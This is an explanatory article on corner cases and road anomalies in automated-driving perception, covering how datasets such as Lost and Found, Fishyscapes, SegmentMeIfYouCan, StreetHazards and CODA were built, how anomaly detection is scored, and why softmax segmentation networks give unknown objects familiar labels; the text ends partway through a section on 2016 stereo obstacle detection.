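# Performance drops of perception models on corner-case and road-anomaly datasets

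## What are corner cases and road anomalies, and how is perception scored?

A perception model for automated driving turns sensor data, most often camera images, into a description of the scene, including where the road runs, where other vehicles and people are, and what obstacles are in the way. Nearly all these models are neural networks that learn from labelled examples. A corner case is a situation or object that is rare or absent in a model's training data and matters for driving, such as a deer or a cardboard box in the middle of the lane. Since 2016, researchers have gathered corner cases into separate datasets because the usual test data contain very few of them.

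Two narrower terms recur in this work. A road anomaly is an object that belongs to none of the classes the model learned to recognise. A road obstacle is any object on the drivable surface, whether the model knows its class or not. A loose tyre in the lane is usually both, while a stationary car there is only an obstacle because the model knows its class. A cow in a meadow beside the road is an anomaly if the model never learned to recognise animals, but it is not an obstacle because it is off the drivable surface.

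### Closed label sets and held-out test sets

Most results on corner cases concern two tasks, semantic segmentation and object detection. In semantic segmentation, the model assigns a class to every pixel of an image. In object detection, it draws a box around each object and gives the box a class and a confidence value. In both tasks, the classes come from a closed label set, a list that developers fix before training.

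Cityscapes, a German-led dataset on which many segmentation networks train, is an example of how such a list is made. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) recorded street scenes from a moving car in 50 cities. Annotators outlined the contents of 5,000 images in fine detail, which took more than an hour and a half per image. The team defined 30 classes but left the rarest out of the benchmark, keeping 19, including road, building, person and car. Annotators marked regions they could not identify as void, and void pixels count neither in training nor in scoring. Rare objects can therefore be missing from the standard score either because their class was excluded or because annotators could not identify them.

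A segmentation network trained on these classes gives each pixel 19 probabilities that add up to one. It has no option for "none of these", so an unfamiliar object gets a familiar label. In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) show a tiger that a leading network of the time labelled "person" with high confidence. Detectors, by contrast, are likely to draw no box around an unfamiliar object. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *CODA*, which presents a detection dataset of road corner cases, that detector training usually treats objects outside the label set as background.

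A held-out test set is labelled data that comes from the same collection as the training data but is not used for training. Cityscapes has 2,975 finely labelled images for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing, and the organisers withhold the test labels. Cordts and colleagues split the images by city, so the test streets do not appear in the training data. Otherwise, the test and training images mostly match. The team used the same camera system and classes for both, recorded both in the same months from spring to autumn, and deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow. They also balanced the three parts by region, city size and time of year. To check the balance, they trained a network on the validation images and scored it on subsets of the test set. Region and city size changed the score by less than 1.5 percentage points. The network scored 3.8 points higher on late-year images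 than on the whole test set, probably because the light is softer under autumn cloud.

The standard score on such a set is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each class one counts, over the whole test set, the pixels the model labelled correctly (true positives, TP), the pixels it wrongly gave to the class (false positives, FP) and the pixels of the class that it missed (false negatives, FN). Then

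IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

and mIoU is the average over the classes. If a model marks 100 pixels as car, is right about 80 of them and misses another 20 car pixels, its IoU for cars is 80/120, or 67%. Cordts and colleagues warn that objects covering a large area of the image dominate the measure.

A high score on held-out images is good evidence that a model will perceive the road adequately only if performance on images from the same collection predicts performance on whatever a vehicle meets, including objects and conditions that the collection lacks. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that a good average on routine scenes does not establish that planners, the components that choose a vehicle's path, are reliable under rare hazards. Testing whether high scores carry over to the road for perception models requires data that contain corner cases, and therefore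 a decision about what counts as a corner case.

### Three meanings of "corner case"

Researchers use the term "corner case" for at least three kinds of difficulty. The first is an object of an unknown class, such as a dog when the detector has learned only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. The second is an unusual instance of a known class, such as an overturned truck, which the model should still recognise as a truck. The third is an unusual appearance or condition, such as fog, darkness or a dirty lens, which changes the whole image even though everything in it is familiar.

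These differences affect what a low score means. A detector with a closed label set fails on dogs by design if it has no label for them, whereas failure on the overturned truck is an ordinary recognition error. Li and colleagues include both kinds of object in CODA if they pose a risk, by blocking or being about to block a possible path of the vehicle, and are novel, either in their class or as instances of a common class. More than 90% of the objects in CODA belong to novel classes. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for segmenting anomalies and obstacles, defines anomalies more narrowly. A car in a colour absent from the training data does not count, because it still fits the class "car". The benchmark has a separate obstacle task partly because class boundaries are fuzzy. For example, people could disagree about whether a rickshaw is an unknown object or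 an odd car, but it is an obstacle in the lane either way.

In an early formal definition, Bolte and colleagues described a corner case as a "non-predictable relevant object/class in relevant location" (*Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, 2019). In *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021), Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues sort corner cases into five levels, from the easiest to detect in theory to the hardest, and describe example situations. The table shows their levels alongside a scheme from 2025.

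| Level | Example from Breitenstein and colleagues | Type under the 2025 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Dead camera pixels; glare at the end of a tunnel | Co-variate |
| Domain | Heavy snow; traffic on the left after a trip to Britain | Co-variate |
| Object | A bear in a residential street | Semantic |
| Scene | A fallen tree on the street | Semantic if the model relies on where objects usually stand; otherwise no corner case |
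| Scenario | A person stepping out from behind a parked trailer | Only partly covered, since the remedy may be more careful driving |

Only the scenario level needs a sequence of images rather than a single frame. Heidecker and colleagues later extended the levels beyond cameras to radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and grouped them into sensor, content and temporal layers. Their chart, reproduced in *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022), includes lidar examples such as black cars that disappear from the measurement. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 16 public datasets and found that they concentrate strongly on the object and scene levels.

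The 2025 scheme comes from Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*. They object that example-based lists reflect what people find difficult and ignore what a given model has seen. A traffic jam, for instance, appears in the older taxonomy as an anomaly, although the automated systems of BMW and Daimler operate exclusively in traffic jams. Their own definition refers only to the training data. If P is the distribution of images x and labels y in the training set, a new sample is a corner case when

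P(x, y) ≈ 0.

In a semantic corner case, such as a bear on an ordinary street, the label and a local patch of the image almost never appear in the training data, but the image as a whole looks normal. In a co-variate corner case, such as fog, the labels are familiar but the whole image looks unlike the training images. Both definitions depend on the training set, so snow stops being a corner case for a model once developers add snowy images to its training data.

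This definition helps in judging test results because it focuses on how the test data relate to the training data. But "approximately zero" has no natural cut-off, as Schmidt and colleagues' own experiment with artificial fog on Cityscapes images illustrates. Their detector could hardly tell the lightest fog from clear training images, and one segmentation network still reached an mIoU of 75.8% in it. In the densest fog, which the detector recognised easily, the network's mIoU was 68.5%. The definition also drops the requirement of relevance, so an odd cloud could qualify as readily as an odd object in the lane. A working definition should therefore include "matters for driving". However, relevance is hard to judge from the object alone. Luo and colleagues point out that the same vehicle may call for stopping, yielding or carefully driving around it, depending on where it stands and how much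 room there is.

### Scoring anomalies pixel by pixel

An mIoU over 19 known classes cannot measure how well a model detects anomalies, because anomalies belong to none of those classes. Anomaly detection methods therefore give each pixel an anomaly score, which is the model's estimate of how much the pixel differs from the known classes. One simple method gives a pixel a higher score when the highest of its 19 class probabilities is lower. The system then flags every pixel whose score is above a threshold.

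Precision, TP/(TP + FP), is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous. Recall, TP/(TP + FN), is the share of anomalous pixels that the system flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Pixel AP (average precision), which some papers call AuPRC or AUPR, is the area under the curve of precision against recall across all thresholds. FPR95 is the share of normal pixels that the system wrongly flags at the threshold where it catches 95% of the anomalous pixels. Better methods have higher pixel AP and lower FPR95. Blum and colleagues rank methods by pixel AP because normal pixels vastly outnumber anomalous ones, and they also report FPR95 because false alarms at high recall matter for safety.

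In this worked example, a model ranks ten pixels, two anomalous (A) and eight normal (N), from the highest anomaly score to the lowest. Each column gives the result of flagging every pixel up to that rank.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | A | N | N | A | N | N | N | N | N | N |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
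| Recall | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the ranks of the anomalous pixels, here (1.00 + 0.50)/2 = 0.75. To catch both anomalous pixels, the system must flag the first four pixels, two of which are normal, so the false-positive rate at full recall is 2/8, or 25%. With only two anomalous pixels, 95% recall also requires catching both, so FPR95 is also 25%. If the second anomalous pixel drops from rank 4 to rank 10, pixel AP falls only to (1.00 + 0.20)/2 = 0.60, but the false-positive rate at full recall rises to 100%, so a system can have a respectable pixel AP even when it has to flag every pixel to find all the anomalous ones.

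Whether 0.75 is a good score depends on the chance level, the score of a random ranking. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give it as the share of positives in the data, here 2/10 or 0.20. For a list as short as this one that figure is too low, because a lucky early hit counts for a great deal. The exact expectation, which Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025) derive in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, is, for a full ranking of N pixels with m anomalous ones,

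E(AP) = (1/N) · [ N(m − 1)/(N − 1) + H(N) · (N − m)/(N − 1) ],

where H(N) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. With N = 10 and m = 2 this gives 0.37, so the toy model scores about twice the chance level. In an image of two million pixels the correction is less than 0.00001, and the chance level is simply the share of scored pixels that are anomalous.

The share of anomalous pixels varies widely between datasets. It is about 14% on Chan and colleagues' anomaly track and about 0.3% on their obstacle track, calculated from their published pixel counts with void pixels excluded. A pixel AP of 20% would therefore be barely better than guessing on the anomaly track but about 65 times the chance level on the obstacle track. FPR95 has a fixed chance level of about 95%, but its practical meaning also depends on the share of anomalies. Where 0.3% of pixels are anomalous, more than three of every four flagged pixels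 would be false alarms even at an FPR95 of 1%.

### Scoring whole objects

Pixel measures favour large objects. Anomalies on Chan and colleagues' anomaly track cover from 0.5% to 40% of the image, so one of the largest can count as much as eighty of the smallest. Component F1 corrects for this by counting connected regions instead of pixels. The benchmark's default procedure cuts the score map at the threshold that gives the best pixel-level balance of precision and recall, then discards very small regions. It chooses that threshold using the labels of the evaluated images, which a vehicle on the road would not have.

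A real anomaly counts as found (TP) if its overlap with the predicted regions that touch it, divided by their union, exceeds a limit τ; otherwise it is missed (FN). A predicted region is a false alarm (FP) if the anomalous share of its pixels is τ or less. The score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP),

averaged over limits from 0.25 to 0.75. A method that finds six of ten anomalies and reports twelve false regions at a given limit scores 12/28, or 43%. The union leaves out predicted pixels that correctly cover a neighbouring anomaly, so one region drawn over two adjacent sheep costs nothing.

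Instance AP is stricter on that point because it requires a separate outline for each sheep. In *OoDIS*, a benchmark for separating individual anomalies (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), each predicted object has a confidence value and counts as correct if its IoU with a real object reaches a set limit. Varying the confidence threshold produces a precision-recall curve over objects. Instance AP is the area under that curve, averaged over ten IoU limits from 50% to 95%. The high limits require nearly exact outlines, so instance AP scores are well below pixel AP scores, and the two are not comparable.

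Average recall (AR) is the main measure for detectors on CODA. It is the share of annotated objects that a detector's boxes match, averaged over the same kind of IoU limits, with a cap on the number of boxes per image. Li and colleagues prefer it to average precision because CODA's annotations cover only the corner cases in each scene, so correct boxes around ordinary cars would lower a detector's precision. However, AR hardly penalises false alarms, and a detector can raise its score by drawing more boxes. RetinaNet, one of the detectors they tested, drew an average of 86 boxes per image, compared with 21 for Cascade R-CNN, and its lead in AR disappeared when both were limited to ten.

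## How were the established datasets built?

Corner cases are so rare in ordinary driving footage that dataset builders have had to search for, stage or create them. For CODA, Li and colleagues kept only 1,057 of the million recorded scenes in one collection. Other teams placed objects on real roads, gathered photographs from the web, pasted objects into existing images or inserted them into a driving simulator. Some withheld a familiar class from training and treated it as unknown. According to Bogdoll and colleagues, most teams defined normal as the 19 Cityscapes evaluation classes, so an object outside those classes can count as unusual even if it is common in everyday life.

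### Objects placed on real roads

*Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016), from the carmaker Daimler and its university partners, was the first public dataset devoted mainly to small road hazards. The researchers chose objects that could plausibly turn up on a road, such as a wooden pallet and a football, and filmed them from a moving car with two cameras mounted 21 cm apart. They recorded 112 stereo video sequences in 13 street settings around Stuttgart, picked for difficulties such as uneven road profiles, distant objects and strong changes of light. Annotators labelled every tenth frame, 2,104 in all.

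They outlined the obstacles finely, marked the free road surface coarsely and left the rest of the scene unlabelled. This was enough for their own detector, which compared the two camera views to find surfaces rising out of the road. They treated some objects less than 5 cm high as harmless and left them out of their results.

The dataset's training part has 51 sequences from eight locations and shows 28 objects. The test part has 61 sequences from five other locations and shows 35 objects, nine of which do not appear in the training part. The other 26 are therefore not new to a method trained on the training part.

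This split explains most of the disagreement over how many object types the dataset contains:

- Pinggera and colleagues give 37, which equals the 28 training objects plus the nine new ones.
- Bogdoll and colleagues give 42. Their categories include harmless objects and humans as well as hazards.
- Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Anomaly Segmentation*, give nine, counting only the test objects that are absent from the training part.
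- Chan and colleagues also list nine for the test part, and seven once they exclude images in which children or bicycles are the obstacles.

Sources also differ on the number of test frames. Pinggera and colleagues report 1,068, but the TensorFlow dataset catalogue lists 1,203 for the released version, and Chan and colleagues use 1,203 too.

Lost and Found labels children and bicycles as anomalies, but Cityscapes has classes for people and bicycles. A segmentation network that correctly labels a child "person" is therefore counted as missing an anomaly. Blum and colleagues corrected this in Fishyscapes Lost & Found, a relabelled selection of the same images. They removed sequences with children or bicycles, thinned out near-identical frames and dropped images without objects. They then labelled the rest of each scene, separating background that fits a Cityscapes class from void. Unlike the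 original labels, the new ones can be used to test whether a method mistakes buildings or parked cars for anomalies. The selection has 100 validation images and 275 test images from separate locations.

RoadObstacle21, the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, also consists of staged scenes. Chan and colleagues took 222 of its 327 test images for the benchmark, and the other 105 came from an earlier project. They photographed 31 types of object, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, on roads in Switzerland and Germany. Lost and Found has several times as many frames, but most are near-repeats from the same videos. When Chan and colleagues used a sequence for RoadObstacle21, they kept only images at certain distances.

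Labels depend on position. Annotators marked the drivable surface as "not obstacle", including patches that look different from the rest of the road, anything enclosed by that surface as "obstacle", and everything outside the road as "void". However, the team chose only objects that are also anomalies with respect to Cityscapes, so the track cannot show whether a method overlooks familiar obstacles.

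Chan and colleagues photographed another 85 scenes at night or in extreme weather such as snowstorms. They kept these in a separate track because the images differ so much from the usual training data. Bogdoll and colleagues report 55 scenes for this track.

### Photographs from the web

Bogdoll and colleagues point out that nobody can deliberately record anomalies that would create real danger. A research team cannot, for example, stage a scene with a live cow or a large boulder in front of traffic. Web photographs avoid this problem because they show objects that someone else has already encountered.

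Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, collected images from the web because Lost and Found covered few objects in fairly uniform settings. Their RoadAnomaly dataset has 60 images of animals, rocks, lost tyres, rubbish bins and construction equipment on or near roads. They outlined the objects by hand with the help of GrabCut, an algorithm that separates a roughly marked object from its background. They selected what looked unexpected, without a detailed written rule for borderline cases.

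Chan and colleagues added such a rule when they turned the collection into RoadAnomaly21. They discarded images that were of poor quality or had no clear road, corrected labels and added 68 new photographs. The new set has 100 images, which leaves room for only 32 of the original 60. It shows 26 types of object, including elephants, aeroplanes and a piano, and every image shows a different place.

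Annotators labelled a region "not anomaly" if it fitted the definition of one of the 19 Cityscapes classes and "anomaly" if it clearly fitted none. They labelled ambiguous regions "void", along with things that fit no class but are of little interest in a street scene, such as mountains, water and street lamps. At least three people reviewed each labelled image in both this track and the obstacle track.

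The void rule leaves a good deal to judgement. Street lamps and tents both fall outside the 19 classes, but a method is penalised for missing a tent and not for flagging a street lamp. Developers would have learned little about driving if methods had also been penalised for failing to flag every lamp post and hillside.

Web collection also has drawbacks. Photographers choose their subjects, so a striking animal is more likely to end up online than a strip of tyre tread. The images come from many countries, cameras and viewpoints, so a network trained on German streets is tested on unfamiliar scenery as well as unfamiliar objects. Anomalies can appear anywhere in the picture, even in the sky, so many pose no danger to the vehicle.

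### Pasted and simulated objects

Because suitable real scenes are scarce, Blum and colleagues created new ones for Fishyscapes Static by pasting objects from Pascal VOC, a general image collection with object outlines, into validation images from Cityscapes. They used twelve classes that do not occur in Cityscapes: aeroplane, bird, boat, bottle, cat, chair, cow, dog, horse, sheep, sofa and television monitor. They discarded objects that were cut off by the edge of the original photograph or too small to see.

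A program chose the size and position of each pasted object at random but kept it off the recording car's bonnet. It placed mammals more often in the lower half of the image, and birds and aeroplanes more often in the upper half. The team set no further limits because it wanted every part of the image to be about equally likely to contain an anomaly, so a sofa can appear halfway up a building. Further processing matched the pasted objects to the look of Cityscapes images. In randomly chosen images, the program added artificial fog to the background so that a method could not find the objects by comparing a test image with the stored Cityscapes original.

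The set has 30 public validation images and 1,000 hidden test images. Cityscapes has only 500 validation images, so some street scenes must appear more than once with different objects. By the team's pixel counts, about 2.4% of the scored pixels are anomalous, more than eight times the share in the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, where the objects are real and mostly small.

Developers may overfit their methods to a fixed set of pasted objects, and Fishyscapes Web is meant to expose this. Every three months, a script searches the web by keyword for recently uploaded pictures with transparent backgrounds and pastes the objects into Cityscapes images. The only manual step is removing unsuitable pictures, such as those with decorative borders. Organisers can then test an older method on objects that its developers could not have used.

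The team also improved the pasting procedure between versions. For example, it added motion blur and a blur that depends on the object's position in the image for June 2019. This makes the pictures more convincing but complicates comparisons over time. If a method does worse on the June version than on the March version, the cause could be either the new objects or the better pasting.

Hendrycks and colleagues objected to pasting altogether. Pasted objects often have telltale edges and the wrong lighting or orientation, so a method might detect these traces instead of the unfamiliar object. Blum and colleagues knew of this risk and included real Lost and Found images partly to reveal methods that respond to image editing.

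Hendrycks and colleagues built StreetHazards by inserting 250 three-dimensional models into CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The simulator rendered each scene with the inserted objects in place, so a sheep, for example, is lit like the street around it. The training set has 5,125 simulated images from three virtual towns, with 12 classes. The validation set has 1,031 images from a fourth town, without anomalies, and the test set has 1,500 images from two other towns, with anomalies.

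The simulator solved the lighting problem, but the scenes can still be implausible. The inserted objects include whales, pirate ships, bathtubs and grenades, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their sizes and locations may be unrealistic. Bogdoll and colleagues found that most of the objects are in places where they do not matter for driving. Because the scenes are entirely artificial, a method that works on StreetHazards may still fail on camera images.

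### Familiar classes treated as unknown

BDD-Anomaly, which Hendrycks and colleagues published alongside StreetHazards, uses real images and treats ordinary objects as anomalies. They took 8,000 labelled images from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, and moved every image containing a motorcycle or a train into the test set. The remaining images contain neither class, so both are anomalies for a network trained on them. This first version had 361 test images. A later version also withheld bicycles, which raised the test set to 810 images and reduced the training set from 6,688 to 6,280. Results from the two versions are not directly comparable.

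This approach is cheap, and it gives objects natural positions and lighting. It also yields many objects, though from only two or three classes. But motorcycles and bicycles are ordinary road users that no developer would leave out of a real system. Both are also Cityscapes classes, so a network trained on Cityscapes has already learned the supposed anomalies and cannot be tested as intended. The dataset measures how a network reacts to classes deliberately left out of its training, which may differ from how it reacts to truly rare objects.

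### How CODA mined ordinary recordings

The datasets described so far are all for segmentation, but CODA's annotators drew boxes instead of outlines. Li and colleagues, most of them at Huawei, built CODA from three existing driving datasets: KITTI, recorded in Germany; ONCE, recorded in several Chinese cities; and the Singapore scenes from nuScenes.

The CODA team gave its two criteria, risk and novelty, working definitions so it could apply them to a large amount of material. For novelty, it used the classes of SODA10M, another Huawei driving dataset, as the list of common objects. For risk, it treated static objects off the road, such as trees and buildings, as not blocking the vehicle's path.

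KITTI and nuScenes were small enough to search through their existing labels. The team took objects that those datasets already marked as uncommon, for instance those in KITTI's "misc" class, and checked them by hand. ONCE has a million scenes, most of them without labels, so the team built an automatic pipeline that suggests possible corner cases from a camera image and a lidar scan. It works in these steps:

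1. **Remove the ground.** The lidar scan is a cloud of points in space. An algorithm finds the points on the ground surface and deletes them, so that the road does not merge with the objects standing on it. Very small items such as tin cans and twigs largely disappear too.
2. **Group the remaining points into objects.** A second algorithm compares each point with its neighbours in the scan and decides whether both lie on the same object.
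3. **Project the groups into the camera image.** The pipeline draws a box around each group, skipping those that have too few points or are more than 50 metres away.
4. **Remove the background.** A segmentation network trained on Cityscapes labels the camera image. The pipeline drops a box if more than 45% of it covers background classes such as road, pavement, building, fence, pole or vegetation.
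5. **Remove what a detector already recognises.** A detector trained on millions of private scenes similar to ONCE looks for common objects. The pipeline drops any box whose overlap with a detected object exceeds an IoU of 0.25.
6. **Check by hand.** People inspect the scenes that still contain a box, discard those without a valid corner case, and label the rest.

The second step rests on simple geometry. Suppose two neighbouring laser beams, separated by an angle α, hit points at distances d₁ and d₂, with d₁ the longer. The algorithm calculates the angle θ at the farther point, between its beam and the line joining the two points:

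θ = arctan[ d₂ sin α / (d₁ − d₂ cos α) ].

If two beams 0.2° apart both hit the back of a car 10 metres away, θ, the angle between the beams and the line joining the two points, is close to 90°. If one beam passes the car and hits something at 12 metres, the line runs nearly along the beam and θ is only about 1°. The pipeline joins two points when θ is above 8°, which at 10 metres allows a difference in depth of about 25 cm between neighbouring points on the same object.

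In the fifth step, Li and colleagues used a detector to remove common objects, even where human labels existed. A detector also works on unlabelled recordings, and it can keep unusual instances of common classes. For example, an overturned truck is labelled "truck", so filtering by label would remove it, but its box stays if the detector fails to recognise it. The ONCE part of CODA therefore favours objects that one strong detector missed.

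The automatic steps removed about 90% of the ONCE scenes, and manual inspection reduced the remainder to 1,057. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, then suggested a class for each object in these scenes and in those from the other two datasets. An annotator corrected the class and the box and added corner cases the pipeline had missed, and two others checked the result. Objects that nobody could identify or classify went into a "misc" class.

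The supplement to CODA suggests that annotators added many objects to those the pipeline proposed. In a test on the 1,057 selected ONCE scenes, the pipeline with its final settings produced 1,522 boxes, whereas the finished annotations contain 4,413 objects. Li and colleagues also show that lowering the share of background allowed in a box from 45% to 15% leaves proposals in only 308 of the scenes. The pipeline thus served mainly to find promising scenes, and people found most of the objects in them. Annotators never saw the scenes in which the pipeline proposed nothing, so the dataset cannot be used to determine how many corner cases the pipeline missed.

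The finished dataset has 1,500 images, with 5,937 annotated objects in 34 classes:

| Part of CODA | Images | Objects | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONCE | 1,057 | 4,413 | 32 |
| nuScenes | 134 | 1,125 | 17 |
| KITTI | 309 | 399 | 6 |

About three-quarters of the images show clear weather, 4% show rain and 9% were taken at night. Most of the objects are traffic facilities such as cones and barriers. These are not rare on real roads, particularly near construction sites, but they count as novel because the SODA10M classes do not include them. Bogdoll and colleagues also mapped the objects' positions in the images and found most of them at the roadside, with little relation to the vehicle's path. The annotators therefore seem to have interpreted "about to block a potential path" broadly.

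Li and colleagues soon added 8,711 scenes to the 1,057 ONCE images to form CODA2022, which has 9,768 images from ONCE and SODA10M. The original pipeline could not process SODA10M because it has no lidar data. Bogdoll and colleagues report that Li's team used FILIP, another model that matches images with text, to suggest labels before people checked them.

According to the official CODA page, the CODA2022 extension contains 80,180 objects in 43 categories. This total is not comparable with the 5,937 objects in the original set, because annotators now also boxed every object in seven common categories, such as cars and pedestrians. For the 36 novel categories, they still boxed only objects that obstruct the road or might do so. The validation and test sets contain 4,884 images each. The validation set covers 29 categories and the test set covers all 43, to simulate a vehicle encountering new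 kinds of objects after its release. The survey by Bogdoll and colleagues lists CODA2022 with 4,884 images and 29 classes, which matches the validation set alone. CODA-LM, a later dataset for vision-language models, adds text to the same images.

### Public and hidden labels

The test labels of Lost and Found, RoadAnomaly, StreetHazards, BDD-Anomaly and the original CODA are public. This makes experiments easy to repeat, but it also lets developers tune a method to those particular objects. Blum and colleagues describe why this is especially damaging for anomaly detection. A developer who knows both the normal images and the anomalies in the test may get a good result from a classifier that separates just those two groups. Such a classifier may be unable to recognise other unknown objects.

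The two benchmarks with hidden labels guard against overfitting in different ways. Fishyscapes requires developers to submit a working program, which the organisers run on images that the developers never see. The organisers can also run old submissions on each new version of Fishyscapes Web. For SegmentMeIfYouCan, Chan and colleagues publish the images but keep the labels private, and developers upload their predictions. This is easier for participants but protects less, because developers can look at the test images and see which objects matter. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may overfit to the benchmark despite the hidden labels.

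Fishyscapes Lost & Found is also only partly secret. Its new background labels are hidden, but its images come from Lost and Found, whose obstacle outlines are public. A model trained on the original dataset may therefore be tested on objects that were in its training data.

Hidden labels also don't guarantee that an object is unfamiliar to a model. Chan and colleagues recommend a network trained on Cityscapes, but they let participants choose the network and training data, including additional images of objects outside the Cityscapes classes. A cow on the anomaly track, unknown to a network trained only on Cityscapes, may be familiar to one trained on thousands of farm photographs, but the benchmark counts it as an anomaly in both cases.

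The table compares the datasets. Figures in brackets are additional public validation images.

| Dataset | Source of images | What counts as unusual | Test images | Object types | Test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found (2016) | Objects staged near Stuttgart | Hazards the team selected, including children and bicycles | 1,068 in the paper; 1,203 in the release | 37, of which 9 appear only in the test part | Public |
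| RoadAnomaly (2019) | Web photographs | Unexpected objects on or near a road | 60 | Animals, rocks, tyres and others | Public |
| Fishyscapes Static (2019) | Objects pasted into Cityscapes | Twelve Pascal VOC classes | 1,000 (30) | 12 | Hidden |
| Fishyscapes Web (2019) | Web objects pasted into Cityscapes | Results of a keyword search | Renewed every three months | Varies | Hidden |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found (2019) | Relabelled Lost and Found images | Objects outside the Cityscapes classes | 275 (100) | 7 in the validation images | Hidden |
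| StreetHazards (2019) | Driving simulator | Inserted 3D models | 1,500 | 250 models | Public |
| BDD-Anomaly (2019) | BDD100K | Classes withheld from training | 361, later 810 | 2, later 3 | Public |
| RoadAnomaly21 (2021) | Web photographs | Objects outside the 19 Cityscapes classes | 100 (10) | 26 | Hidden |
| RoadObstacle21 (2021) | Objects staged in Switzerland and Germany | Any object on the road | 327 (30), plus 85 at night or in extreme weather | 31 | Hidden |
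| CODA (2022) | KITTI, nuScenes and ONCE | Objects that pose a risk and are novel | 1,500 | 34 | Public |
| CODA2022 (2022) | SODA10M and ONCE | Novel objects that obstruct the road or might | 4,884 (4,884) | 43, including 7 common | Separate test half |

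## How did segmentation models do on unknown objects?

In tests on several of these datasets between 2016 and 2021, segmentation networks that scored well on Cityscapes were usually bad at finding unknown objects. Much of the problem comes from the network's last step, which converts raw scores into class probabilities.

### Why an unknown object gets a familiar label

For every pixel, a segmentation network calculates one raw score, or logit, per class. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, z_K of the K classes into probabilities:

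p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)].

Because these probabilities add up to one, the network must divide all the probability among the classes it was trained on. The table gives made-up logits for a network with three classes: road, person and car.

| Pixel shows | Logits (road, person, car) | Probabilities (road, person, car) | 1 − highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian | 5, 9, 6 | 1.7%, 93.6%, 4.7% | 0.06 |
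| A tiger | 1, 5, 2 | 1.7%, 93.6%, 4.7% | 0.06 |
| The edge between a car and the road | 2, 0, 1.8 | 51.2%, 6.9%, 41.9% | 0.49 |

Each of the tiger's logits is four lower than the pedestrian's, so the evidence for all three classes is much weaker. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so both pixels are classified as "person" with 94% probability. The last column shows maximum softmax, the simplest anomaly score. It gives the tiger the same score as the pedestrian and a far lower one than the harmless edge of the car. Maximum softmax would flag the tiger only if its three logits were nearly equal, which would give each class about a third of the probability.

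Ordinary training does not correct this, because it rewards high probability for the labelled class of known objects and ignores void pixels. The network is therefore never trained to give low confidence on a tiger. Chan and colleagues note that segmentation networks tend to be overconfident even on objects absent from their training data, which prevents developers from finding such objects by looking for low confidence.

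The danger of such an error depends on the label. A vehicle that mistakes a tiger for a person still has reason to stop. *Fishyscapes* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019), a workshop version of the benchmark paper, shows a worse case, where the network labelled a dog "road" with high confidence. A planner that relied on this output alone would treat the lane as clear.

### Stereo detection in 2016

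A detector that measures the shape of the scene avoids the problem because it needs no class labels. The method that Pinggera and colleagues published with Lost and Found in 2016 measures shape using disparity, the shift of a point between the left and right camera images, which is larger for nearer points. Disparity changes steadily from one image row to the next on a flat road, because lower rows show road that is closer to the car, but it stays almost the same across rows on an upright surface facing the camera.

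The detector takes a small patch of the left image and looks for a plane in space that would explain how the patch appears in the right image. It does this once for free space, allowing planes that tilt up to 25° from a level road, and once for obstacles, allowing planes up to 45° from upright. It then reports an obstacle if

ln p(images | best obstacle plane) − ln p(images | best free-space plane) > ln γ,

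where γ is a threshold that developers choose. Since the detector tests each patch separately, it can cope with bumps and dips. An older method in the comparison fitted a single surface to the whole road, and it did much worse on the test part of Lost and Found, where the road profiles are more difficult.

Pinggera and colleagues' detector could find obstacles just 5 cm high from 20 metres away, where they are less than six pixels tall in the camera image. On a measure that gives every object equal weight, it covered about 40% of the obstacles' area at an average of three false detections per frame. The faster of its two versions could process up to 20 frames a second.

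The detector missed a piece of square timber because the timber was too low, as did every other method in the comparison. Disparity becomes less reliable with distance, and the detector makes no decision about patches with too little texture. It detects road obstacles but cannot identify them or tell whether they belong to a known class.

*Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (Ramos, Gehrig and colleagues, 2016), from a team that overlapped with Pinggera's, combined this stereo method with a trained network. The network sorts pixels into free space, unexpected obstacle and background, and was trained on Cityscapes and Lost and Found. Unexpected obstacles were therefore a class with labelled training examples, unlike the unknown objects in later benchmarks.

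The system describes possible obstacles as narrow vertical strips called Stixels. For each strip it combines three confidence values: a from the network, b from the stereo detector and c from a simpler check of the disparities. With π as the assumed probability of an obstacle before looking at the evidence, the combined probability is

p = πabc / [πabc + (1 − π)(1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)].

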